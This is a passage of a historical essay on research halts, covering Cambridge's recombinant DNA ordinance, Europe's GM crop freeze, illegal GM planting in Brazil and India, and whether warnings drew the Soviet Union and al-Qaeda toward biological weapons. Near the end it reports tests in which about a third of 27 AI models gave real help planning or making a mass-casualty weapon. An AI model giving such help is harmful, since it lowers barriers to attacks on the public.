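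On 7 July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion* (1976) by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the moratorium as a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city. But Science for the People complained at the time that less restricted experiments were continuing at Harvard and MIT, and the group was probably right.

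The council appointed a review board of residents, none of them a working researcher, to judge the danger to the city. When the three-month ban ran out, the council voted unanimously to extend it by another three months. Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban* that, according to the board's chairman, the university scientists had already agreed to the extension. Complying had little effect on Harvard, whose P3 laboratory did not open until the end of October 1978, but more on MIT, which already had one.

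The board heard both sides and concluded that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional precautions. In February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined a unanimous vote for the board's plan. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who had steered the plan through, said the city could not stop the research anyway, because scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

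The ordinance allowed P3 experiments, prohibited P4 and created a local biohazards committee. David Baltimore, a biologist at MIT, complained to his university that the ordinance forbade work that NIH allowed. The city's health commissioner knew of nowhere else in the world with such prohibitions.

### Why Biogen chose the city

Biogen had spread its laboratories over several countries so that no single city or government could stop its work. When it began looking for an American site in January 1980, an investor warned that the Cambridge committee would limit what it could do, but the company chose Cambridge anyway.

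Biogen's lawyer told McKibben, in *The Gene-Splicers Return*, that there was "a degree of predictability" in dealing with Cambridge. Biogen was seeking permission to build, so it had reason to flatter the city, and it also hinted that it might take its 100 jobs elsewhere. But Scheffler found the same explanation in the company's internal documents. A vice-president wrote that the battle in Cambridge "has been fought", while surrounding communities remained uncertain. Officials in Malden, one of those communities, had already raised concerns about the work.

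Biogen's inquiry also revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its 1977 rules in 1978. The company worked with the city on a new ordinance, which the council passed by eight votes to one in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed. It included a procedure for large-scale production, which the original rules had not covered. Biogen cared more about getting a final decision than about lenient terms. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full annual review of its permit, because that could close a laboratory on which it had spent millions.

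Somerville, next to Cambridge, had never passed any rules because no university there was doing genetic engineering research. In early 1981 a company called the Genetics Institute proposed a laboratory there. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the aldermen refused a permit and began considering a complete ban. The company went to Boston instead, where its arrival led to another local fight and another ordinance. It settled in Cambridge in 1982. Although Somerville had no restrictions, a company that wanted to build there had to go through the argument that Cambridge had finished in 1977.

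Scheffler argues that this certainty also mattered to lenders and property developers. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to use for anything else. Venture capitalists wanted to pay for scientists, not buildings, so young companies needed bank loans. Banks feared that angry neighbours might delay or close a project, and some asked the Cambridge committee to confirm that a company had gone through the city's approval process.

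By the early 1990s the biotechnology industry's association was offering towns a model ordinance similar to Cambridge's. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on genetic engineering. Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that 130 biotechnology companies held permits in Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe conclude in *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) that the city's ordinance, the most restrictive in the country when it was adopted, helped to anchor the industry there.

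### Rules, universities and other towns

Being near a university was a stronger reason for Biogen's choice, according to the same internal documents that support Scheffler's argument. The company's American scientific advisers said that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance", which in practice meant Cambridge. The founders of the Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. The universities drew these companies to the area, and clear rules helped them choose among the sites nearby.

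The ordinance did not quickly persuade banks to lend, either. *David Clem* (Scheffler, 2023) is about a councillor who questioned the scientists sharply at the 1976 hearings and later became a developer of laboratories. Major banks hesitated to finance Clem's first project in the early 1980s, so he and his partners had to mortgage their homes. He succeeded by offering discounted space within walking distance of MIT. A decade later, biotechnology companies were still complaining that banks would not lend to them. Local approval had removed one of the banks' worries, but most of the companies still had no product to sell.

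Cambridge also had a growing financial interest in approving biotechnology projects. It had lost much of its manufacturing, and in 1980 Massachusetts voters limited taxes on residential property, which made commercial development more valuable to cities. In 1982 Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he wanted the company's jobs and taxes but would have to "roast" him at the public hearing. That June, while Biogen was negotiating to build a pilot factory, one of its technicians poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. Officials asked pointed questions, but the factory opened a year later. Settled rules may have helped the project survive the accident, but the promise of jobs may also have helped.

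Berkeley, California, which also has a leading university, adopted an ordinance identical to Cambridge's, but scientists and entrepreneurs came to see the two cities in opposite ways, Lowe and Feldman (2008) report in *Constructing entrepreneurial advantage*. They attribute the difference to how much Cambridge did to inform residents and involve them in the decision. Geography may also have played a part. Cetus, a Berkeley company, could put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville before that city had any rules. When Emeryville passed some, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. Biogen found no equally convenient place to avoid regulation near Harvard and MIT.

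Elsewhere, too, rules were not enough to create an industry. According to Cambridge Day, eight other cities and two states passed laws on DNA research after the Cambridge debate. None of those cities gained a cluster of companies as dense as the one around MIT. The ninety communities near Boston are also poor evidence that rules create an industry, because many adopted theirs after the industry had arrived, hoping to attract some of it.

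A region could become a leading biotechnology centre without strict local rules. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the company chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation in other communities, and the San Francisco Bay Area became one of the leading centres. *Accounting for Emergence and Novelty in Boston and Bay Area Biotechnology* describes both regions as successful but says they developed in very different ways.

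The certainty Cambridge offered companies was valuable largely because the earlier alarm had made other places unpredictable. Robert Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that residents had taken the scientists' willingness to pause as a sign that the work was dangerous. If the public had never become worried, Somerville might have been as safe a choice for companies as Cambridge. The rules seem to have moved companies a few miles within the Boston area, with much less effect on how fast the technology advanced.

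## Bans on genetically modified crops and illegal planting

A farmer who has genetically modified seed can plant it without the building and permit that a biotechnology company needs. Governments that tried to halt modified crops therefore had to control what thousands of farmers planted, as well as what a few companies developed. The European Union largely managed this, but in Brazil and India illegal seed spread faster than regulators could control it.

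Almost all the genetically modified crops now grown are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant, or both. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant or "Bt" plants carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a toxin that kills certain insect larvae. Both kinds came into wide commercial use in 1996.

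### Europe's freeze on approvals

The EU approved a modified crop for planting in October 1998 and then stopped approving new ones. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend new applications until a stricter law on safety, labelling and tracing was in place, according to *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004). Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001.

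No statute imposed the freeze, and the EU denied it existed when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that a WTO panel found in 2006 that there had been a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute and decided that several countries' own bans on approved crops lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether modified crops were safe.

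Approvals resumed in 2004, but almost all were for imported food and feed. European farmers who wanted a modified crop were left with MON810, a Bt maize that resists the corn borer and dates from 1998. In 2012 it covered 1.35% of the EU's maize area, according to EUbusiness. Spain, which grows about 95% of it, planted almost 70,000 hectares in 2025, about 40% less than in 2012. In *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US agriculture department, Guerrero (2025) calls MON810 obsolete and says it appeals only to farmers whose fields the corn borer attacks. In the United States, modified varieties account for 93% of the maize area, according to a student thesis by Allmark (2025).

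In 2015 a new directive let EU member states prohibit cultivation for reasons other than safety, and 19 of them opted out for all or part of their territory. The opt-outs did not change what farmers planted, because none of the five countries that grew MON810 was among the 19, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. The EU had halted the growing of modified crops much more than their use, since European livestock still ate modified soybeans and maize from the Americas.

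### What happened to the research

A company has to test a modified crop outdoors before it can apply to sell it, so requests for field trials are a rough guide to what is being developed. EU requests fell 76%, from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, while American requests numbered 900 to 1,100 a year, according to an article GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*. The totals are not directly comparable, because a European request covers 2.6 years on average and an American one covers one year. But Lheureux and Menrad found no similar decline in the United States.

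This crude difference-in-differences comparison suggests a large European loss, but it can't show how much of the loss the freeze caused, because European consumers were turning against modified food in the same years. Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003) reports that two-thirds of large companies had cancelled at least one project, but only about 22% of those surveyed gave legal uncertainty as the main reason for cancelling. Trials of crops with altered starch or fats were becoming less common in the United States too, so some of the cancelled projects would probably have ended anyway.

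Research recovered only partly once approvals resumed. The European Commission (2008) recorded a low of 56 requests in 2002, counting all organisms and not just plants, followed by a gradual rise. WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012) reports more than 100 requests in 2009 and 41 in the first five months of 2012, only ten of which concerned plants with new or improved traits. *Focus on Contamination Risks*, by Ohne Gentechnik, a group representing producers of unmodified food, counts 27 approved trials in six European countries in 2025.

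In January 2012 the German chemical firm BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science division from Limburgerhof to Raleigh, North Carolina, close two smaller sites in Germany and Sweden, and cut about 140 jobs in the unit. A board member blamed a "lack of acceptance" among European consumers, farmers and politicians, according to DW's *Giving in?* (2012).

Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012) reports that BASF kept laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. The company stopped developing its potatoes for European growers, including Fortuna, which resisted late blight, rather than moving that work to America. The net-delay formula would count this decision as displacement, since BASF kept working on crops for the Americas and Asia. But the potatoes were abandoned, because nobody in Raleigh had a reason to finish a product meant for Europe.

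Amflora, another of the abandoned potatoes, produced starch for industry. The EU approved it for cultivation in 2010, but growers stopped planting it the following year. Its failure suggests that modified crops would have struggled in Europe even without a freeze.

### Smuggled soybeans in Brazil

Herbicide-tolerant soybeans rose from 0.8% of Argentina's soybean crop in 1996–97 to 72.6% two seasons later, according to GRAIN, a campaign group. Brazil's biosafety commission cleared the same soybeans in 1998, but opponents went to court. In June 1999 a federal judge banned sales until the government had set biosafety rules, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Brazilians boil over ban on altered beans* reported. An appeal court upheld the ban in 2000.

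Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, the southern state that borders Argentina, planted smuggled seed without waiting for the courts to decide. According to a 1999 press report republished by the farm-policy institute IATP, they had already grown it for two or three seasons and could cut their herbicide costs by about 20%. MercoPress (2012) reports that Embrapa, Brazil's state agricultural research company, dates the first smuggling to 1998. If the farmers' account is right, smuggling began a year or two earlier, and the court did not create the black market, which existed because Argentina had legal seed before Brazil did.

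Harvested soybeans also grow into plants like their parents, so a farmer who has bought one smuggled bag can save seed from the crop and does not need to buy from smugglers again.

The government gave way in stages. In March 2003, facing a large illegal crop, it issued Decree 113, which allowed sales on the domestic market for that year only. In August one judge on a panel of three lifted the court's ban, and in September the other two restored it. Seventeen days later, Decree 131 let farmers plant seed they had saved themselves, provided that they didn't sell it or take it to another state. Borges (2004) gives a timeline of these events. According to an article reposted as GMWatch's *Monsanto may lose GM royalties in Brazil*, a 2005 law legalised modified crops after it had become clear that smuggled seed accounted for about three-quarters of the soybeans in Rio Grande do Sul. Farmers put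 the share above 80%.

So no more than about a quarter of the state's soybean crop still complied with the ban when it ended. But modified soybeans covered only perhaps 15–20% of Brazil's soybean area in 2004–05. Seed from Argentina suited the south but not the tropical regions further north, and breeders could not sell adapted varieties while the ban lasted. By 2012 modified soybeans made up 85% of the national crop, on some 25 million hectares.

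If the spread that followed the 2005 law had begun in 1998, Brazil would have reached any given level of adoption seven years sooner. The true delay must be shorter than this rough estimate, because farmers were already planting the crops illegally before 2005. For growers near the Argentine border, the delay may have been negligible.

Smuggling continued after Brazil legalised genetically modified soybeans. In 2005 a state legislator reported a company for selling modified maize seed that had apparently come from Argentina, according to an article that GMWatch reposted as *Brazil contraband transgenic maize causes alarm*.

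### Pirated cotton in India

In 2001, India required approval before anyone could sell Bt cotton, though it had not banned the crop. Approval was slow. Mahyco, the Indian partner of the American company Monsanto, applied that June after five years of development, and the regulator told it to repeat its field trials.

That summer, bollworms devastated cotton in the state of Gujarat but spared fields sown with a hybrid called Navbharat 151. Mahyco grew suspicious, tested samples and found the Bt gene, according to Mother Jones' *Biotech's Black Market*. D. B. Desai, a former Mahyco employee, owned Navbharat Seeds, which sold the hybrid. In India Environment Portal's interview *Unfair ban*, the company said it had bred the cotton by conventional crossing and had not known that the parent plants contained the gene. Monsanto could not sue for infringement because India did not then grant patents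 on seeds.

Officials learned that nearly 11,000 acres in Gujarat were planted with the illegal cotton. On 18 October the regulator ordered the state to uproot and burn the crop and compensate the farmers. The state government replied that this would be difficult because farmers had already picked the cotton twice. Less than two weeks later, the regulator settled for having the state buy the remaining harvest, destroy the seeds and store the fibre. The Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001) gives both orders.

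Many of these farmers had not meant to break any rule. One told Bunsha, in *A can of boll worms*, that a shopkeeper had recommended the seed and that he learned what it was from the television news. Others knew or hoped that their seed was genetically modified. Cotton Grower's *10 Years of Bt in India* describes a group from Gujarat who travelled 800 miles to a government cotton institute in May 2001 to have their seed tested, and were delighted that it contained the Bt gene. If the date is right, a public laboratory was testing illegal seed for farmers and confirming that it was Bt five months before the regulator acted.

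The regulator cleared three of Mahyco's hybrids from April 2002, on condition that growers also plant ordinary cotton around their Bt fields. The illegal crop probably made refusal harder, but Mahyco's application was already well advanced, and the illegal crop covered 11,000 acres, a tiny part of India's cotton. This case is therefore weaker evidence than Brazil's soybeans that illegal planting can overturn a ban.

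The illegal trade continued after approval. Approved seed cost 1,600 rupees a packet, and BioSpectrum lists about a dozen unapproved brands that sold for less. In June 2003 the regulator was still complaining about illegal production in Gujarat. Farmers later turned to unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton, and some said openly that they would keep using it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *With India dragging its feet on approving new insect-resistant Bt GMO corn* (2022). Some of this non-compliance is a response to slow approval, but some is ordinary piracy that would exist under any rules.

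### The aubergine moratorium

India treated its first modified food crop differently. In October 2009 the same regulator cleared a Bt aubergine, also from Mahyco, which resists a caterpillar that bores into the shoots and fruit. Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, held public hearings around the country. On 9 February 2010 he imposed an indefinite moratorium, citing the lack of scientific consensus and the opposition of state governments.

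Bangladesh approved Bt aubergine in October 2013, using the gene that Mahyco had developed, and the first 20 farmers received seedlings early in 2014. The Bangladeshi programme had begun years before the Indian moratorium, so the moratorium probably did not displace the crop to Bangladesh. But it meant that Bangladeshi farmers could legally use an Indian invention that Indian farmers could not.

In 2019 officials confirmed that a farmer in the Indian state of Haryana was growing a small plot of Bt aubergine, and destroyed the crop. Nobody has surveyed the country's aubergine fields, so there may be other cases, but there is no sign that the crop has spread the way soybeans did in Rio Grande do Sul. It is not clear why the moratorium seems to have held so well, since aubergine growers spray heavily against the caterpillar and have a good deal to gain from the seed, which has been available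 in a neighbouring country since 2014.

### Why some bans held

Whether growers planted banned crops illegally depended partly on how much they stood to gain. *GM Crops and Trade Policies* (Han, 2026) cites a review of studies worldwide in which modified crops raised yields by 22% and farm profits by 68% on average, but the gains varied widely. Modified cotton could save an Indian grower's whole crop in a bad bollworm year. A grower in northern Europe with few corn borers would have gained little from smuggling MON810 maize, and Spanish growers who needed it could buy it legally.

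Illegal planting also depends on how easily farmers can copy the seed. Farmers usually buy new maize seed every year, because the grain they harvest from a hybrid gives a weaker and less uniform crop. Anyone supplying illegal maize would therefore have to run a seed business and risk attracting notice. Cotton in India was also mostly hybrid, so piracy there involved companies and brand names, while Brazilian farmers could multiply soybeans on their own land.

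Inspectors tended to arrive after farmers had planted, when enforcing the law meant destroying voters' income. Brazil's government and the Indian regulator both backed down at that point. The Indian regulator could not get the crop burned even though it had offered compensation.

Buyers may have been the strongest influence. Most food manufacturers in Spain removed modified ingredients to avoid having to label them, Guerrero reports. Importers' preferences also spread European restrictions to other continents. Hansen and Wingender (2023) report in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* that Mexico permitted modified soybeans in 2012 but immediately withdrew the permission because honey producers feared for their exports to the EU, and that many African governments ban modified crops with the same market in mind. The United States made a similar argument to the WTO panel,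 though as a complainant it had an interest in doing so.

A restriction in a large market led governments elsewhere to restrict the crop as well, which is close to the opposite of displacement. The American limit on stem-cell funding, by contrast, had left other countries free to go ahead. Cotton is an exception, but it supports the explanation. Nobody eats the fibre and it crosses borders without special permission, so growers had little to fear from foreign buyers, and modified cotton has spread much further towards its potential than modified maize.

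### An estimate of the loss

Hansen and Wingender also made the most ambitious attempt to measure the losses caused by the bans. They compared yields of 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019, using a method that adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. They tested whether yields of a crop with modified varieties, such as cotton, rose relative to those of a crop without them, such as wheat, after a country allowed planting, and by more than in countries that never allowed it. This removes the influence of anything that affects all of a country's crops equally, such as drought or a new farm subsidy.

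Ten years after approval, yields of the affected crops were about 40% higher than they would have been without it. On that basis, modified crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019, and lifting every ban ten years earlier would have added another $69 billion. The world therefore gained only about a third of what existing modified crops could have added.

The $69 billion estimate relies heavily on extrapolation from the 2% of crop and country combinations in the data that ever had approval, and conditions elsewhere may differ. The method predicts that modified maize would raise India's national maize yields by 64%, which is a very large gain to expect from two traits. The calculation also values the extra output at existing prices, although 28% more maize would surely lower the price. Other researchers have found smaller effects. An earlier cross-country study that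 Hansen and Wingender cite found no significant effect on yields, and a 2016 Purdue University model predicted that banning modified maize, soybeans and cotton worldwide would raise food costs only modestly.

In one respect the figure may be too low, because it leaves out crops that companies abandoned or never started, like BASF's potatoes.

Hansen and Wingender found no effect of genetic modification on maize, soybean or rapeseed yields in countries with a climate and income like those of the United States, though farmers there may still save on pest and weed control. Most of the forgone output was in poorer and warmer countries, above all in Africa. By this estimate, Europe kept out a technology that would not have raised its harvests much, while the countries that lost most included some that had followed its cautious approach to protect their exports.

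### Gene-edited plants and the length of the delay

The European freeze lasted about five years, but its effects have lasted much longer. MON810 is still the only modified crop that EU farmers may plant, 28 years after its approval. Europe did not catch up when the freeze ended, because companies had stopped developing crops for the European market. No other halt in biotechnology seems to have so clearly delayed a technology's use for so long in the place that imposed it, even if consumer hostility was partly responsible.

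In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants altered by gene editing, a newer technology, fell under the existing law on genetically modified organisms, even if the editing had added no foreign DNA. Breeders have run about 100 field trials of such plants in Europe, including Britain, since 2016, according to *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) by Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering.

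The EU adopted lighter rules on 17 June 2026. They will apply from 17 July 2028, a decade after the court's decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) treats an edited plant like an ordinary one if the same changes could have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Plants with more complex edits stay under the old law, as do all plants with genes from species they could not cross with.

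Lawmakers also denied the lighter treatment to edited plants designed to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide. The reform will therefore do little for anyone in Europe who wants these traits, which farmers in Brazil and India planted illegally to get.

One reason for the change was that the old law was hard to enforce for edited plants, as the regulation acknowledges. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, which is how Indian officials identified Navbharat 151, but they often cannot distinguish an edited plant from one with a natural mutation. Tests would therefore be much less likely to catch someone smuggling edited seed.

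## Whether public warnings spread interest in a technology

Farmers in Brazil and India planted illegal seed because it saved them money or protected their crops, and the bans added little to its appeal. But some critics of halts believe that a warning can itself create demand. They argue that when scientists or officials call a technology dangerous, the news may reach someone who had never heard of it, or never cared, and who then learns how powerful it is and starts working on it. This new effort counts as entry in the net-delay formula.

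The claim that a warning sped up a technology by spreading interest in it needs evidence at each step. Heavy news coverage after a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it unless similar discoveries that nobody warned about received less coverage. To show that the news changed someone's mind, a historian needs letters, memoirs or interviews that record what the person knew beforehand. The person must also have decided to work on the technology after the warning and because of it. Even then, the warning speeds up the technology only if the people it attracts do more work than it discourages others from doing.

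### The Soviet biological weapons programme

People who think halts backfire often cite the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s the United States gave up biological weapons, governments signed a treaty banning them, and biologists publicly warned about recombinant DNA. During the same years the Soviet Union was building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the programme back to 1928. In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders greatly enlarged it and decided to use genetic engineering. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement for a congressional hearing, dates their approval to the end of 1971. The table combines the two accounts with the events at Asilomar.

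| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 November 1969 | President Nixon ends the American biological weapons programme |
| 1970 or early 1971 | The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly urges Soviet leaders to apply modern biotechnology to weapons |
| Mid-1971 | American agencies stop sending the Soviet Union false reports of a continuing US programme |
| 1971 | The Soviet Union drops its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons; its leaders issue a secret edict on military biotechnology and approve the expansion |
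| 10 April 1972 | Governments sign the Biological Weapons Convention |
| 1974 | A second Soviet edict promotes biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry |
| July 1974 | Berg's committee asks scientists to put off some recombinant DNA experiments |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar conference meets |
| March 1975 | The Biological Weapons Convention enters into force |

Soviet leaders approved the expansion about two and a half years before the 1974 letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. They acted before Cohen and Boyer had developed the method that alarmed Berg's committee. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that some Soviet delegates at Asilomar were already involved in the weapons programme. The conference did not discuss biological weapons, because the treaty seemed to have dealt with them. The warnings might still have helped Soviet biologists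 ask for more money later, but neither Zilinskas nor Leitenberg reports any sign of it.

Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the decision to Ovchinnikov, who wanted to modernise Soviet biology. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who promised huge harvests. Lysenko lost his influence after 1964, but by then Soviet biologists were far behind. Ovchinnikov was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee. He probably concluded that its members would pay for modern biology only if he presented it as a military need. He supposedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure the remark is genuine.

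Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Smirnov needed a new argument for the programme because some defence ministry officials thought a growing nuclear arsenal had made biological weapons pointless.

Soviet biologists noticed Western work in genetics without needing a warning. Aleksandr Baev, who helped set up the country's first laboratory for molecular biology and the genetics of microorganisms, recalled noticing a paper that Jon Beckwith's group published in *Nature* in November 1969 and news that the US Congress had granted geneticists $10 million. Beckwith's group had also told reporters that it feared misuse of such work, but Baev does not mention that. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov's experience was probably similar.

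Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. KGB officers told scientists in the programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had only moved the work to companies and universities, a claim his colleagues would have found hard to disprove.

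The renunciation therefore failed to reassure the Soviet military, but it did not necessarily provoke the expansion. Soviet generals usually copied new American weapons, so an open American programme would probably have given Smirnov an even stronger argument. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have helped Smirnov's opponents, since the Americans had also concluded that these weapons had little military use.

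American agencies tried to mislead the people who felt this distrust, and may have made it worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to pass on claims that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages had stopped by mid-year.

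According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought in their 2012 history that this campaign might have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision. The dates fit either view, because the messages continued while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. But the messages were secret lies about a rival's programme, so they are not evidence about public warnings.

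We know the order of events better than the motives. Russia keeps the documents secret, and most of the people who have talked were scientists in the programme's civilian branch, who had no access to top-level decisions. We know about Ovchinnikov's memorandum mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989. He never read it and had heard about its contents from friends. Researchers obtained some Central Committee papers in 2006, but these date from 1986 to 1992. Leitenberg and Zilinskas acknowledge that they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

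The treaty may have helped the programme in another way. Britain's draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspection, but the Soviet and American negotiators removed both provisions, so a government could sign, let its rivals disarm and continue its own programme in secret. The Soviet Union did this for years, and the outside world learned the scale of its programme only after Pasechnik and others described it.

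Nobody has shown that Soviet leaders signed to gain this cover. Keeping the weapons secret also meant they could not deter anyone. The treaty and the renunciation stopped American work, and nobody can say how large the Soviet programme would have become without them. The episode is good evidence that a halt without inspection can fail to bind a determined state, but poor evidence that calling for a halt gave that state the idea.

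### The message on the Kabul computer

Al-Qaeda is a better example for the publicity argument, because one of its leaders wrote that warnings had drawn his attention. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief, about a book he was reading on biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message and reports that the two men started a modest weapons programme the following month.

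The message came from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal's (2004) summary of Cullison's article in *The Atlantic*, somebody had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand documents.

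So a thief and a seller had handled the machines before any reporter or investigator saw them. But the story has independent support. Searchers at a half-built laboratory near Kandahar and a nearby training camp found letters to Zawahiri from a Pakistani microbiologist whom al-Qaeda had recruited. The recruitment fits Zawahiri's advice in the message to find a specialist.

Zawahiri's message is a rare private admission that an opponent's warnings spread interest in a technology, but he was probably not thinking of scientists who wanted a halt. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that he may have meant William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to dramatise the danger of a biological attack. The message is therefore evidence about the effect of officials publicising a threat, and only indirectly about the effect of calls to stop research.

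Zawahiri may also have exaggerated how little the group had known. Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) traces al-Qaeda's work on them to a longstanding ambition. Former CIA director George Tenet thought the interest began after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear effort as another possible reason for the interest.

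About six weeks before Zawahiri sent his message, *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din 1999) described confessions that the group already had such weapons. The defendants were on trial before an Egyptian military court, so their statements are weak evidence, and al-Qaeda's later failures make them hard to believe. It seems most likely that al-Qaeda already wanted some weapon of mass destruction and that public warnings drew its leaders towards biological weapons.

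The group's interest did not lead to a weapon. The programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the microbiologist complained about money and could not obtain what he needed. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the replacement had only a bachelor's degree. The group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion in October 2001.

In CTC Sentinel (2026), the terrorism researcher Peter Bergen concludes that terrorists have produced only crude weapons because the barriers were high. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its attack on a crowded subway killed 13 people.

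Bergen fears that artificial intelligence and synthetic biology will lower these barriers. He cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which about a third of 27 AI models gave real help with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack. If such help makes amateurs more capable, publicity will become more dangerous even if it attracts no more of them than before.

The net-delay formula measures the pace of a technology, and by that measure al-Qaeda's programme was too small to matter. But one successful attack could do enormous harm without advancing the technology. Officials who speak about such a threat therefore have more reason to worry about reaching the wrong person than do scientists who call for a pause in ordinary research.

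The information that officials and scientists publish may matter more than whether they sound alarmed. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet programme learned from technical American reports and from two books by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American programme during the Second World War. The list of references that Zawahiri sent to Atif also included one of Rosebury's books. Readers can learn from a general warning that a weapon exists, but they need much more than that to build one.

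### Attention after the biotechnology warnings

Calls for restraint in biotechnology have usually reached scientists, investors and students, who are very different from weapons planners. The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference brought publicity. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts 16 journalists at Asilomar, and *Rolling Stone* covered the meeting at length. But no study appears to compare this coverage with that of similar discoveries, or to estimate how many students, grant applications or investors it brought into the field.

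Around 1975 William Rutter, who had rebuilt UCSF's biochemistry department, tried to persuade Abbott Laboratories to start a genetic engineering programme. Rutter had advised the firm for years, and one of its scientists had worked in Berg's laboratory and wanted to return to Abbott to start one. In the Science History Institute's *The Emergence of Biotechnology* (1997), Rutter says that he was "totally unsuccessful". He and the other scientist both left. Eli Lilly and Merck did support work in the field, but Rutter recalls that Lilly was interested only in insulin and Merck only in a hepatitis B vaccine. This is one scientist's memory after two decades, but it shows that managers could know about the technique and still decline to invest in it.

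Some of the people who acted early had learned about the technique in other ways. Niels Reimers, the Stanford licensing manager, had read about it two months before Berg's committee published its warning. Robert Swanson, who later founded Genentech with Boyer, became interested over lunch with the Nobel prizewinner Donald Glaser. Swanson then telephoned scientists until Boyer agreed to meet him. He made these calls some months after Asilomar, so the publicity may have helped him decide whom to call, but the lunch seems to have mattered more.

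The controversy influenced what Rutter worked on. After his department came under scrutiny in 1977 for using an uncertified plasmid, he began to weigh the research's benefits against its risks more carefully. He says this was one reason he chose to develop a hepatitis B vaccine. But Rutter was already in the field, so the dispute redirected his work rather than bringing in someone new.

The effect of the bird-flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 seems to be no better measured. The argument over the two H5N1 papers must have brought them readers who would otherwise never have read a virology journal. But any newcomers to the field would have to be weighed against the work that American virologists dropped under the tighter rules that followed.

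Counting citations could not settle the question. An ethicist who discusses the danger, a scientist who tests a vaccine and a virologist who extends the original experiments may all cite the same paper, but only the virologist is clearly advancing the disputed research. A useful study would separate these kinds of work and compare the number of follow-up experiments with the number for similar virology papers that caused no dispute. Researchers could do the same with grant applications and doctoral projects, although rejected applications would be hard to obtain.

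The 1974 letter would be harder to study this way, because scientists had only just begun to use the method and their experiments were bound to multiply anyway.

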